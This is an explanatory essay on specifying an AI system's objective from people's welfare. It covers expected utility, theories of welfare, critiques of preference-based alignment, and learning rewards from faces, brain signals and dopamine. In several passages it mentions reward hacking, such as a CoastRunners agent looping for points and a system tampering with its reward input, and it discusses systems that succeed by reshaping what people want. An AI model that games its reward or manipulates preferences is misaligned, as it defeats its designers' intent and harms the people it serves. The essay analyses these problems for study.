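# Specifying an AI system's objective from people's welfare when their utility functions are unknown

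## The problem and the terms it uses

Specifying an AI system's objective from people's welfare means defining what the system should bring about by how good each outcome would be for the individuals it affects. Welfare is how well an individual's life goes for that individual, on any theory of what that involves. The objective is the quantity that designers train or program the system to maximize. No one has a table that gives a number for each person's welfare under every outcome. If designers had one, they would only need to decide how to combine the numbers and then do a great deal of computing.

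People cannot work out their own utility functions by introspection. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe human goals as often vague and hard to put into words. They ask whether an instruction to "make us happy" would mean pleasant experience, general satisfaction with life or something else to a machine. They also distinguish a system that serves its operator from one that serves society. A recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network can do what its owner wants while making politics more polarised. An objective based on welfare has to count everyone the system affects, so the designer is missing the utility functions of a whole population.

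### Scoring outcomes and choosing the best

The designer in this problem is a consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the position as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. According to PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism*, all versions rank outcomes and then derive the status of actions from where their outcomes rank. This leaves open what makes an outcome good, so even a theory on which right acts are those that increase the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist, though implausible. The designer's theory is of the kind philosophers call welfarist, meaning that every value used in the ranking concerns individual welfare.

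Classic utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, is the best-known case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates eleven claims in it, including that pleasure is the only good, that the total matters rather than the average, that a benefit counts the same whoever gets it, and that only the best available act is right. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a designer can keep some and drop others.

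One of the eleven has to go at once. On the classic view, rightness depends on what actually happens. Suppose that Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes: her act was wrong, though perhaps blameless. A system choosing in advance has only probabilities to work with. What it can use is an expected score, an average of the outcomes' scores weighted by how likely each outcome is:

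EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes act a, U(o) is the score of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The system takes the act with the highest EU.

This is already an optimisation target. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, extends it to an agent that acts repeatedly. Write h for the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far, u(h) for the utility of that history, and ρ for the agent's model of how the world responds. Then

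v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The upper line takes the best value the agent can reach with its next action a, multiplies it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and adds present utility. The lower line averages value over the observations o that might follow the action. Applying the two lines in turn covers every possible future, much as a chess program considers moves and replies. The agent's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, is to take the action with the highest v(ha).

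In Hibbard's example, a robot must decide whether to shoot a hitman who threatens a victim. Shooting scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots. The arithmetic is trivial, but the ethical judgments are all in the values Hibbard chose for the various combinations of dead, wounded and unhurt, and a designer does not have those values.

### Why reinforcement learning fits, and what comes with it

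In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) therefore expects such systems to be easier to align with moral theories that also call for maximising something over time under uncertainty than with other theories. He names act utilitarianism as the most famous theory of this kind.

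Gabriel also discusses moral views that fit optimisation less well. Some require only that people have enough of certain goods. Others hold that individuals have rights which no gain to other people can override. The standard illustration is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs. Adding up the lives favours the operation, but most people think it abominable. Gabriel suspects it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent will respect rights if it learns by following an optimisation function. The most promising technique he knows of adds constraints to the optimisation, but programmers must specify the constraints fully in advance, and the trained agent tends to respect them only approximately.

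Hibbard would reply that a utility function can express rules too, by scoring each history on the number and severity of the rules that the agent breaks in it. A page on the Alignment Forum likewise notes that utility functions can implement theories close to deontology, the family of views that judge acts by duties and rights. This is correct, so an agent can have a utility function without being a consequentialist about welfare. But a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh any finite penalty for breaking a rule, and Korinek and Balwit add that it is difficult to say how large the penalty should be. Gabriel's point therefore holds in a weaker form. A designer can write many moralities as something to maximise, but those that rule out trade-offs lose the most when written this way.

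Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning brings "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism" into the machine, and that the familiar problems of AI safety are those of utilitarianism under new names. An objective that covers one aspect of the world and ignores the rest produces harmful side effects, much as a utilitarian may violate rights while pursuing the general good. Reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way its designer never intended, corresponds to Bentham's remark that the parlour game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Gabriel's example of reward hacking is an agent in the computer game CoastRunners that drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that tampers with its own reward input resembles a person who plugs into Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, which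 supplies pleasant feelings but nothing real.

Reinforcement learning resembles hedonistic utilitarianism in maximising a quantity, but that quantity need not be pleasure or anyone's good. It is whatever number the designer chose as the reward. Reinforcement learning also lacks utilitarianism's impartiality, because the learner maximises its own reward, which takes other people into account only if someone designed it to. Roff's stronger point is that designing the reward is itself a normative choice, including the parts a designer settles without noticing.

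The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick answered the worry that a maximiser will miscalculate by denying that people should calculate utilities before every act. They held that utility was the standard of right action and need not be the method for deciding how to act. Roff doubts that this separation holds. She argues that the standard often becomes a mere decision procedure, and that the utilitarian and the reinforcement learner are in the same logical position. At least in a simple learner, maximising reward is both the standard and the method, so an error in the standard directly affects behaviour. A designer can still separate the two. Just as an investor who cares only about returns may do best to buy an index fund and stop calculating, a designer who cares only about welfare may do best to train a system on something safer than an estimate of welfare.

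### What a utility function is

So far "utility" has meant little more than a score. In decision theory it has an exact meaning, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. They considered preferences among gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and they imposed four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
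- *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as K, and M at least as good as L, then M is at least as good as K.
- *Continuity*: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- *Independence*: if M is better than L, then mixing each of them with the same share of a further gamble K leaves the M mixture better.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function that gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. That function is the person's utility function.

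Continuity suggests a way to measure a person's utility. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. For any outcome in between, the person compares having it for certain with a gamble that gives either the best outcome or the worst. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between the two options.

The spacing of the utilities therefore matters as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose two walkers both like best to be dry without an umbrella, next best to be dry with one, and least to be wet. If the first walker's utilities for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the first walker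 should take it. If the second walker's utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the second walker should leave it. Leaving the umbrella gives each walker a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The first walker values being dry with an umbrella as much as a 0.5 chance of the best outcome, while the second values it as much as a one-third chance. A system that knew only people's rankings would give both walkers the same advice, which would be wrong for one of them.

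The preferences fix nothing beyond the spacing. Multiply all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them all, and every choice stays the same:

U′(o) = x · U(o) + y, with x > 0

Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit. The zero and unit of a utility scale are also conventions, set separately for each person, so a utility of 10 for Alice need not equal a utility of 10 for Bob. Interpersonal comparison, the judgement that one person gains more than another, is therefore a separate problem.

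People may not have utility functions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the idea that expected utility covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Korinek and Balwit warn that people pursue several goals whose strength changes from moment to moment, which may produce behaviour that no utility function fits. A designer can still make some progress by treating the function as a simplified model of a person, but it models the person's preferences, which can differ from their welfare. For example, people may prefer to give money away, or to die so that their child will live, and it would be odd to conclude that dying made their own lives go better.

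### Choosing and feeling

Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility, or how good or bad an outcome feels. They distinguish it from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices.

Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten which one shocks him, so he is indifferent between them. His choices therefore reveal equal decision utilities, even though using one of the toasters hurts him. A system that learned his utility function from his choices alone would correctly infer that he has no preference, and would keep letting him get shocked.

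People with ordinary memories show a milder version. In one study, patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the whole procedure. Their later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. In a randomised study of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what came before, and this group remembered the procedure as less bad despite having more discomfort in total. Since people generally choose to repeat the episode they remember as better, they can choose the one with more total pain. Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, review further such evidence and conclude that people do not reliably forecast how much they will enjoy what they choose.

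The experiments show that what people choose differs from what gives them the best experience often enough that a designer must say which the system should serve, or whether it should serve some other idea of a good life. They do not prove that experienced utility is welfare. Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis applies where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard.

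### Rewards and social welfare functions

Reward signals and reward functions both differ from welfare, though the terms sound similar. A reward signal is a signal inside or from a learner, such as a brain response, a smile or a rating, that reinforces whatever led to it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and that an analyst assumes the learner is maximising over time. In software the two nearly coincide, because an engineer writes the rule and the program outputs the numbers. DeepMind's early game-playing system, for instance, used the score in Atari games as its reward. Nobody wrote a reward function for human beings, so an observer can record a smile but has to infer the function. Reward is also uneven evidence of welfare, since a gambler at a slot machine gets plenty of reinforcement without, on most views, getting a better life.

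Hibbard points to a related difference between rewards and utility functions. Researchers studying reinforcement learning treat the reward as part of the problem, set by the environment, whereas the designers of an ethical system choose its utility function as part of the solution and are responsible for it.

The last term to define is the social welfare function, a formula that turns all individuals' welfare levels into one score for an outcome. Korinek and Balwit give two standard examples. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. The Rawlsian or maximin function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses the welfare of the worst-off person as the score. They understand why such formulas appeal to AI developers, whose training methods already maximise an objective, but they caution that a bad welfare function does harm even when the people who chose it mean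 well.

### A hall with three possible uses

We use one small example throughout. A system manages a hall that can hold a concert (A), hold a class (B) or serve as a quiet room (C), and its choice affects three people. We stipulate that one common scale measures how good each use would be for each person.

| Use of the hall | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concert | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
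| B: class | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C: quiet room | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The system has none of these numbers. Its designer must first decide which concept of welfare the entries are supposed to measure, then find evidence of it in what Ana, Ben and Chloe do, say or show. The designer must then put the three people's results on one scale and choose a formula to combine them. The system has an objective to optimise only after these steps, and once it has optimised that objective, the designer has to check whether the outcome was good for the three people. Some methods combine several steps, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does when it trains a system on many people's comparisons of its outputs. These methods still settle what happens at each step, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

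## Choosing what counts as good for an individual

Chloe's score of 10 for the quiet room could measure how pleasant she would find the afternoon, how strongly she wants the room, or how much the room would help her towards something worth having, such as a degree. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds along these lines. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want.

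The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes the question of which things are good for a person from the question of what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both think that a holiday would be good for Chloe, the hedonist because she would enjoy it and the desire theorist because she wants it. This disagreement rarely matters while people mostly enjoy what they want, but it matters a great deal to a designer because a system that searches hard for high scores will find the unusual outcomes that people want but wouldn't enjoy, or would enjoy but don't want.

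### Pleasure

For hedonists, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. On Bentham's version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and its duration. If i(t) is the intensity of someone's pleasure at time t, with pain counted as negative, then welfare over a whole life is

W = ∫ i(t) dt

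A system would have to estimate i(t) from people's reports, faces or brain activity, which assumes there is one quantity to estimate. The pleasures of eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share a single feeling. Some hedonists reply that pleasures are like colours, which differ greatly but are all colours. Others define a pleasure as any experience the person wants to continue, which makes hedonism hard to distinguish from a desire theory.

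Bentham's formula also allows a long enough duration to make up for almost any lack of intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. If the human life has an average intensity of 100 and the oyster's has 0.01, the oyster's life scores higher once it lasts more than 800,000 years. Other positive numbers would change only how long the oyster has to live. Some people accept this result, but many would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

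Mill answered that some kinds of pleasure are better by nature than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds can judge which is better. A designer who followed Mill would collect comparisons only from people who have experienced both pleasures. The usual objection is that if the pleasure of Shakespeare is better than a more intense and longer-lasting pleasure, something other than pleasantness must make it better, so the theory is no longer hedonism.

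Nozick's experience machine is a more pressing problem for a designer, since a capable system might build something like it. A person in the machine might believe they were writing a great novel when they were not. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and not merely to feel as if they were doing them. A system that maximised pleasure would put everyone in the machine and score close to the maximum, even though, if Nozick is right, it would have made their lives much worse.

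Hedonists can admit that the machine seems bad but deny that this is evidence against hedonism. People who pursue pleasure directly never become absorbed in a book or a game, so they tend to get less pleasure than people who value these things for their own sake. The conviction that real achievement matters could therefore be a habit that increases pleasure, and the Encyclopedia presents this as the hedonist's strongest reply. But the reply explains why pursuing pleasure directly fails for people, and a machine that supplied absorption along with pleasure would avoid that problem. A designer who accepts the reply should be willing to build the machine, and a designer who is unwilling has a good reason not to make pleasure the whole objective.

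### Getting what one wants

Desire theories easily explain what the machine's user lacks. The user wanted to write a novel, and no novel exists, so the desire is unfulfilled. These theories also became dominant in economics because they have a practical advantage, which is that people's choices can be observed publicly, while their pleasures are private and hard to measure. AI developers have followed the economists. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used systems rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences also means matching their values.

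It is hard to say which desires should count. Someone in a rage may briefly want to do something that would end or wreck their life, and a system that served present desires would help them do it. A system that instead added up fulfilled desires over a lifetime could raise a person's score by making them an addict. Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, in a world where the supply is free and never runs out. Each dose fulfils a strong desire and so adds to the total.

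Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves this problem, since few people want to be addicts. It does not handle the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. For such cases, desire theorists appeal to informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts.

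A system can observe what the monk chooses, but it can only guess what he would choose if he were better informed. Also, if the real monk still does not want to be a gardener, making him one fulfils none of his desires. The Encyclopedia classifies a theory on which this benefits him as an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to find out what is on the list.

Information does not fix every bad preference either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. For example, a woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may have stopped wanting an education, and telling her about schools may not revive the desire. A system that satisfied her preferences would have little to improve, and it might score higher by lowering her hopes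 even more than by opening a school. The paper accepts informed preferences as a partial solution when people are simply learning about the world or themselves, but not when an oppressive or addictive environment has changed what they value.

Malicious preferences raise a similar problem. A designer could count only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare. This excludes a man's wish to see his rival suffer, but it also excludes a parent's concern for a child. To count the parent's concern but not the man's malice, the designer needs a moral standard that does not come from the preferences.

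Some desire theorists accept the strange cases. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. These theorists say that this life is best for her if she really is informed and has no neurosis. Their view is at least consistent, and it protects her from people who think they know better. Aristotle's objection is harder for them to answer. He held that people want things because they think them good, rather than the reverse. A novelist, for example, wants to write a great book because she thinks such a book is worth writing. If Aristotle was right, her desire is fallible evidence about what is good for her.

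### Lists of goods

Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* summarises what philosophers usually put on an objective list. The list includes goods of experience, such as pleasure, happiness and the enjoyment of beauty, and social goods, such as friendship and virtue. The rest involve developing and using one's abilities: knowledge, achievement, rational activity, and excellence in work and play. The list is attractive because it agrees with most people's judgements about the cases above. The experience machine contains no real friends or achievements, Parfit's drug adds nothing on the list, and the monk might gain a good deal by leaving.

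To use a list, a system has to measure each good and know how much each one matters. In the simplest version,

W = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where each g is the amount of one good in the person's life and each w is its weight. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that any general theory could supply the weights, because the comparisons depend so much on context. The Encyclopedia replies that people do compare such goods, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. They do, but they manage it one decision at a time, and a designer needs numbers that hold for cases nobody has considered.

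Critics also ask who decides what goes on the list. As the Encyclopedia points out, every theory of welfare ultimately rests on reflective judgement, so this objection does not count against lists in particular. But a list does give the designer more work, because they have to judge every item and every weight.

Sen and Nussbaum's approach counts capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and to be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat more. A system with this target would measure people's options and not rate anyone as worse off for leaving some unused. This target resembles objectives that maximise people's power to reach whatever goals they have, except that someone must still decide which capabilities matter.

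If objective list theories are false, a system that relies on one would err by being paternalistic. It might fill a person's days with knowledge and achievement that they neither enjoy nor want. Some theorists avoid this with a hybrid view, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if it also pleases them or fulfils one of their desires. Others add autonomy to the list.

The Encyclopedia mentions the further defence that a theory of welfare does not by itself tell anyone how to act, so someone can hold a very elitist view of the good life and still oppose all interference. This works for a philosopher but not for a system whose only objective is welfare, because it has no separate principle against interfering. Counting autonomy as one good among many helps only partly, since enough of the other goods will outweigh it. The designer would have to add a constraint from outside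 the theory of welfare, and would face the difficulties Gabriel found in specifying one.

Measuring welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives requires assumptions about what is good for them, and scholars disagree about what those assumptions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists who use such surveys probably take some form of hedonism for granted. According to a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, life-satisfaction theories are really desire theories about one's life as a whole. A designer who uses the ratings still has to specify what they measure.

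### Testing a target before using it

Butlin offers a criterion that does not require settling on a theory of welfare. Suppose a system learns a set of a person's values and scores lives by how well they meet them. The set is a good target only if a life that scored highly would be good for that person. It is not enough that good lives tend to score well. Most good lives contain plenty of laughter, but a life engineered to contain as much laughter as possible could be dreadful.

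Butlin suggests two rough checks. The first is to ask which of the usual objective goods a high-scoring life might lack. The second is to be wary of any target that gives high scores to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. A hedonist would object to the second check, since it assumes the experience machine is bad. The check still makes sense as a precaution, because a designer who is unsure about hedonism risks much more by building the machine than by delaying it.

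The criterion is useful because people value things in several ways, and researchers often don't distinguish between them. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that the literature used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as alignment targets.

 Butlin distinguishes four ways of valuing, and each can fail the test.

| Way of valuing something | Butlin's examples | How a high score could go with a bad life |
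|---|---|---|
| Choices, or dispositions to choose | Preferences, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's sense | The amnesiac keeps using the toaster that shocks him |
| Evaluative attitudes | Desires, intentions, beliefs about what is good, comparative judgements | The monk sincerely judges it best to stay, knowing nothing else |
| Subpersonal values, which the brain assigns to actions and outcomes | The values that reinforcement learning models posit | A habit persists after the person has stopped enjoying it |
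| Dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable | Reward functions, dispositions to take pleasure | Brain stimulation supplies the response without its usual cause |

Butlin sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism about reward functions, the most basic values on the list. The other three kinds of value all fail because they depend partly on what a person happens to have learned or experienced.

### Whether preferences can represent values

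Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case against preferences as a target. They object to a group of assumptions they call preferentism: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, and that aligning an AI system means satisfying the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

They argue in part that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks one option above another without the reason. Suppose Ana prefers a concert to a class. She may love live music, want company or dislike the teacher. A system that knows only her ranking cannot tell whether she would also like a recorded concert, or a class with a different teacher. On their account, people first evaluate options by separate standards such as beauty or helpfulness, then weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. To predict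 what Ana would endorse in a new situation, a system needs to model her standards as well as her ranking.

Sometimes a person cannot weigh the goods at stake against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in the secure country would make them prefer it, but they may well remain just as torn. This violates completeness, one of the four conditions for having a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and suggest representing such preferences with several scores or a range of scores, so that the system can recognise a hard choice and leave it to the person.

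Preferences also change, yet *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that methods for training language models still treat them as uniform and fixed, even when the methods are meant to accommodate different values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a passing taste.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning preferences as a single score is reasonable for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. For a general assistant, they would replace preferences with the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting the person's autonomy, letting their values develop without manipulation, and refusing to harm others. This may be a better way to build an assistant, but it does not give a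 consequentialist an account of welfare. An assistant could meet all these standards while the person's life went badly, and deciding what helps someone requires some idea of what is good for them.

A good case for using preferences survives much of this criticism. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements train a model: they may extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide. The argument from adaptive preferences is strong against treating a person's preferences as the final authority on their welfare, but much weaker against treating them as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe the preferences that developers collect as information about what people care about. People usually know things about their own lives that no designer does, and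 a designer who ignores their complaints loses the best warning that a theory of welfare is wrong.

Pattison (2025) gives a different defence in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, arguing that developers can improve a system by making local judgements of better and worse, without first describing perfect justice, and that the option that looks closest to an ideal is not always the next best. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison concludes that preference-based methods are normatively sound because they target evident harms and allow repeated correction.

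This argument is persuasive for removing hate speech from a chatbot's answers, where people can recognise an improvement. It is less persuasive for a system that optimises people's lives over decades, because a series of small changes that people prefer at each step can lead to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Pattison's own 2025 draft names long-term planning and positive duties as areas where an account of the ideal may matter again, and promoting people's welfare involves both.

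### Ben and the feed

Suppose Ben spends three hours every evening watching recommended videos. He enjoys the feed and prefers it to the alternatives. He used to spend two of those hours with friends and one learning the guitar, and has given up both.

For a hedonist, the answer depends on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose an hour of the feed is worth 6 units of pleasure to Ben, an hour with friends 7, and an hour of guitar practice 3. Tonight the feed gives him 18 units and the old routine would give him 17, so a system that considers one evening at a time chooses the feed. A year later, loneliness may have reduced the feed to 4 units an hour, while regular practice would have raised the guitar to 6. An evening of the feed would then give him 12 units, and the old routine would give him 20. A hedonist would call the feed a mistake and blame the system's short horizon rather than hedonism.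 But if Ben never became lonely, the hedonist would have no objection to the feed.

A desire theorist who counts only what Ben chooses each evening also picks the feed. If asked about the next ten years, Ben might say he wants to keep his friends, and then his desires about his life as a whole would count against the feed. He might also change his mind if he learned what he had lost over the past year. But the feed may have helped form his preference for it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that succeed by changing what people want. The designer could consult Ben's preferences from before he had the feed, but would need a reason to trust them over his current ones.

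Under an objective list theory, Ben has gained some pleasure but lost friendship, knowledge and a developing skill, so his old routine was better for him unless pleasure has a very large weight. The result is more mixed under a capabilities theory, because he can still pick up the guitar whenever he likes, but friends he has ignored for years may no longer be there. Neither theory determines what the system should do. Locking the feed at eight o'clock would override Ben's choice, but telling him that a friend is free tonight would leave the choice with him and could be good for him under all three theories.

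The case is harder if Ben knows what he has given up, would give it up again, and never feels lonely. Hedonists and desire theorists would then say that the feed is good for him. So would someone with the hybrid view, if Ben now finds his friends tedious and the guitar a chore. A strict objective list theorist would say that his life has become worse without his noticing. More data about Ben would not settle the disagreement, because everyone already agrees on what he feels and wants.

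## Learning from reward signals in people and animals

A designer might hope to get by without deciding which theory is right about Ben and the feed. People smile, frown, relax and give star ratings, and their brains respond to events, whatever theory of welfare they hold. A system could learn what produces the responses that usually go with a good life, and then produce more of them. The procedure has four steps:

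1. Choose a reward signal, such as a smile, a tone of voice, a heart rate, a brain response or a rating.
2. Record it from many individuals in many situations, and train a model to predict the signal from the situation.
3. For each policy the system might follow, predict every individual's signal at every moment, and add up the predictions.
4. Follow the policy with the highest sum.

Write xₜ for the situation at time t and ŝᵢ(xₜ) for the signal the model predicts from individual i. The objective for a policy π is then

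J(π) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ ŝᵢ(xₜ) ]

where E is the average over the ways the world might respond to π.

This formula contains no utility function, so nobody has to compare gambles or have consistent preferences. The procedure could in principle cover babies and dogs, who cannot answer questions about their lives, which is an advantage over any method that depends on language or considered choice.

The sums require assumptions. Adding over time treats two moments at 0.4 as equal to one moment at 0.8, but a smile detector's units may not work this way. The zero point also matters. If the detector gives 0.1 to a mildly miserable face, a long enough life of mild misery will outscore a short happy one. Adding over individuals assumes that 0.8 from Ana means the same as 0.8 from Ben. Finally, a model trained only on smiles can predict them perfectly and still be wrong about welfare.

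### Robots that learn from faces and brains

Researchers have tried versions of this procedure on small tasks, usually with simulated robots. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that read people's faces. One used expressions and gestures to update an agent's policy in real time. The other classified people's emotional states as "happy" or "sad" and used the labels as positive or negative reward. Brain signals could extend this approach to people who cannot move or speak.

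Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains tend to produce a recognisable pattern called an error-related potential. Kim trained a small neural network to estimate the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained this pattern, and set the reward to

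r = 1 − p

so a stretch that looked 80% likely to be a reaction to an error earned the robot 0.2. Kim added this to ordinary rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. The robot was a simulated arm that had to carry a red can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. With the brain signal it learned better than with rewards for the task alone, and often came close to an arm trained on a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand. This held even for some people whose signals the network could classify only slightly better than chance.

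However, Kim replayed recordings from a public dataset of the 12 people watching a real robot, so none of them saw the simulated arm. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can use a noisy error signal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would have liked what the simulated arm did.

The weight given to the brain signal also matters. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the success rate was 0.22 without the signal, 0.37 when the signal had a weight of 0.3, and 0.14 when it had a weight of 0.5. The spread around each figure was larger than any of these differences, so the exact weights mean little. But the results don't support the idea that a system does better the more it relies on the signal.

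Santaniello and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. Their 21 participants, aged 19 to 27, either watched a simulated robot pick up and place a cube or steered the robot themselves. When participants only watched, the experimenters made the robot choose badly about half the time. A decoder classified the actions as good or bad from the brain recordings alone, with an F1 score of 0.67 to 0.72. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. The score fell to between 0.47 and 0.50 when the decoder sorted actions into three grades.

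The researchers tried putting the decoded brain signal into different parts of the learning algorithm. It helped most when they used it to adjust the robot's estimates of how good each action was. When they added it to the reward, as the four-step procedure specifies, the robot learned about as well as it did without the signal. They tested only one algorithm on one task, so adding the signal to the reward may work better elsewhere.

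The more basic limitation is that the labels trained the decoder to predict whether an action was close to what a near-optimal robot would do, which Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the participant thought of the action. The experimenters already knew what the robot should do and used people's brain signals to tell it indirectly. A designer who wants to learn what is good for people doesn't have that knowledge in advance.

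### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

A designer might look for a signal closer to reward itself, and the obvious candidate is dopamine. To see what dopamine might measure, it helps to start with an algorithm called temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate V of the total reward it can expect from each situation. After each step it compares that estimate with what it has just found out:

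δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. The difference δ is the prediction error. The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new information:

V(now) ← V(now) + α · δ

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns.

Suppose a bell always comes before a drink of juice worth 8, with α = 0.5 and no discounting. The first time, the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 8 and the bell's value rises to 4. The second time, the juice produces an error of 4 and the bell's value rises to 6. The third time, the juice produces an error of 2. Because the bell arrives without warning, it also begins to produce an error as its value rises. Eventually the bell produces an error of 8 and the juice an error of 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −8.

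Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much as if they signal reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls this account one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not without controversy. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism by replacing natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. They argue that the circuit linking dopamine neurons with their targets carries out the temporal difference learning algorithm. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* links an EEG response in people to the same kind of error, which moves from the outcome to the cue as they learn.

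Other results fit the algorithm less well. On the standard account, an animal's dopamine response to the cue and the dip in dopamine when the reward fails to arrive should develop together, or the dip should come first. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the response to the cue appeared after about 25 trials in which the reward was left out, and the dip only after about 107. The paper favours a retrospective account, in which animals look back from a reward to what came before it, but allows that a modified prediction-error model might also explain the delay. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective account against an experiment that was designed to test between the two kinds of account and seemed to count against it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic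 action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, argue that some dopamine signals carry no information about value.

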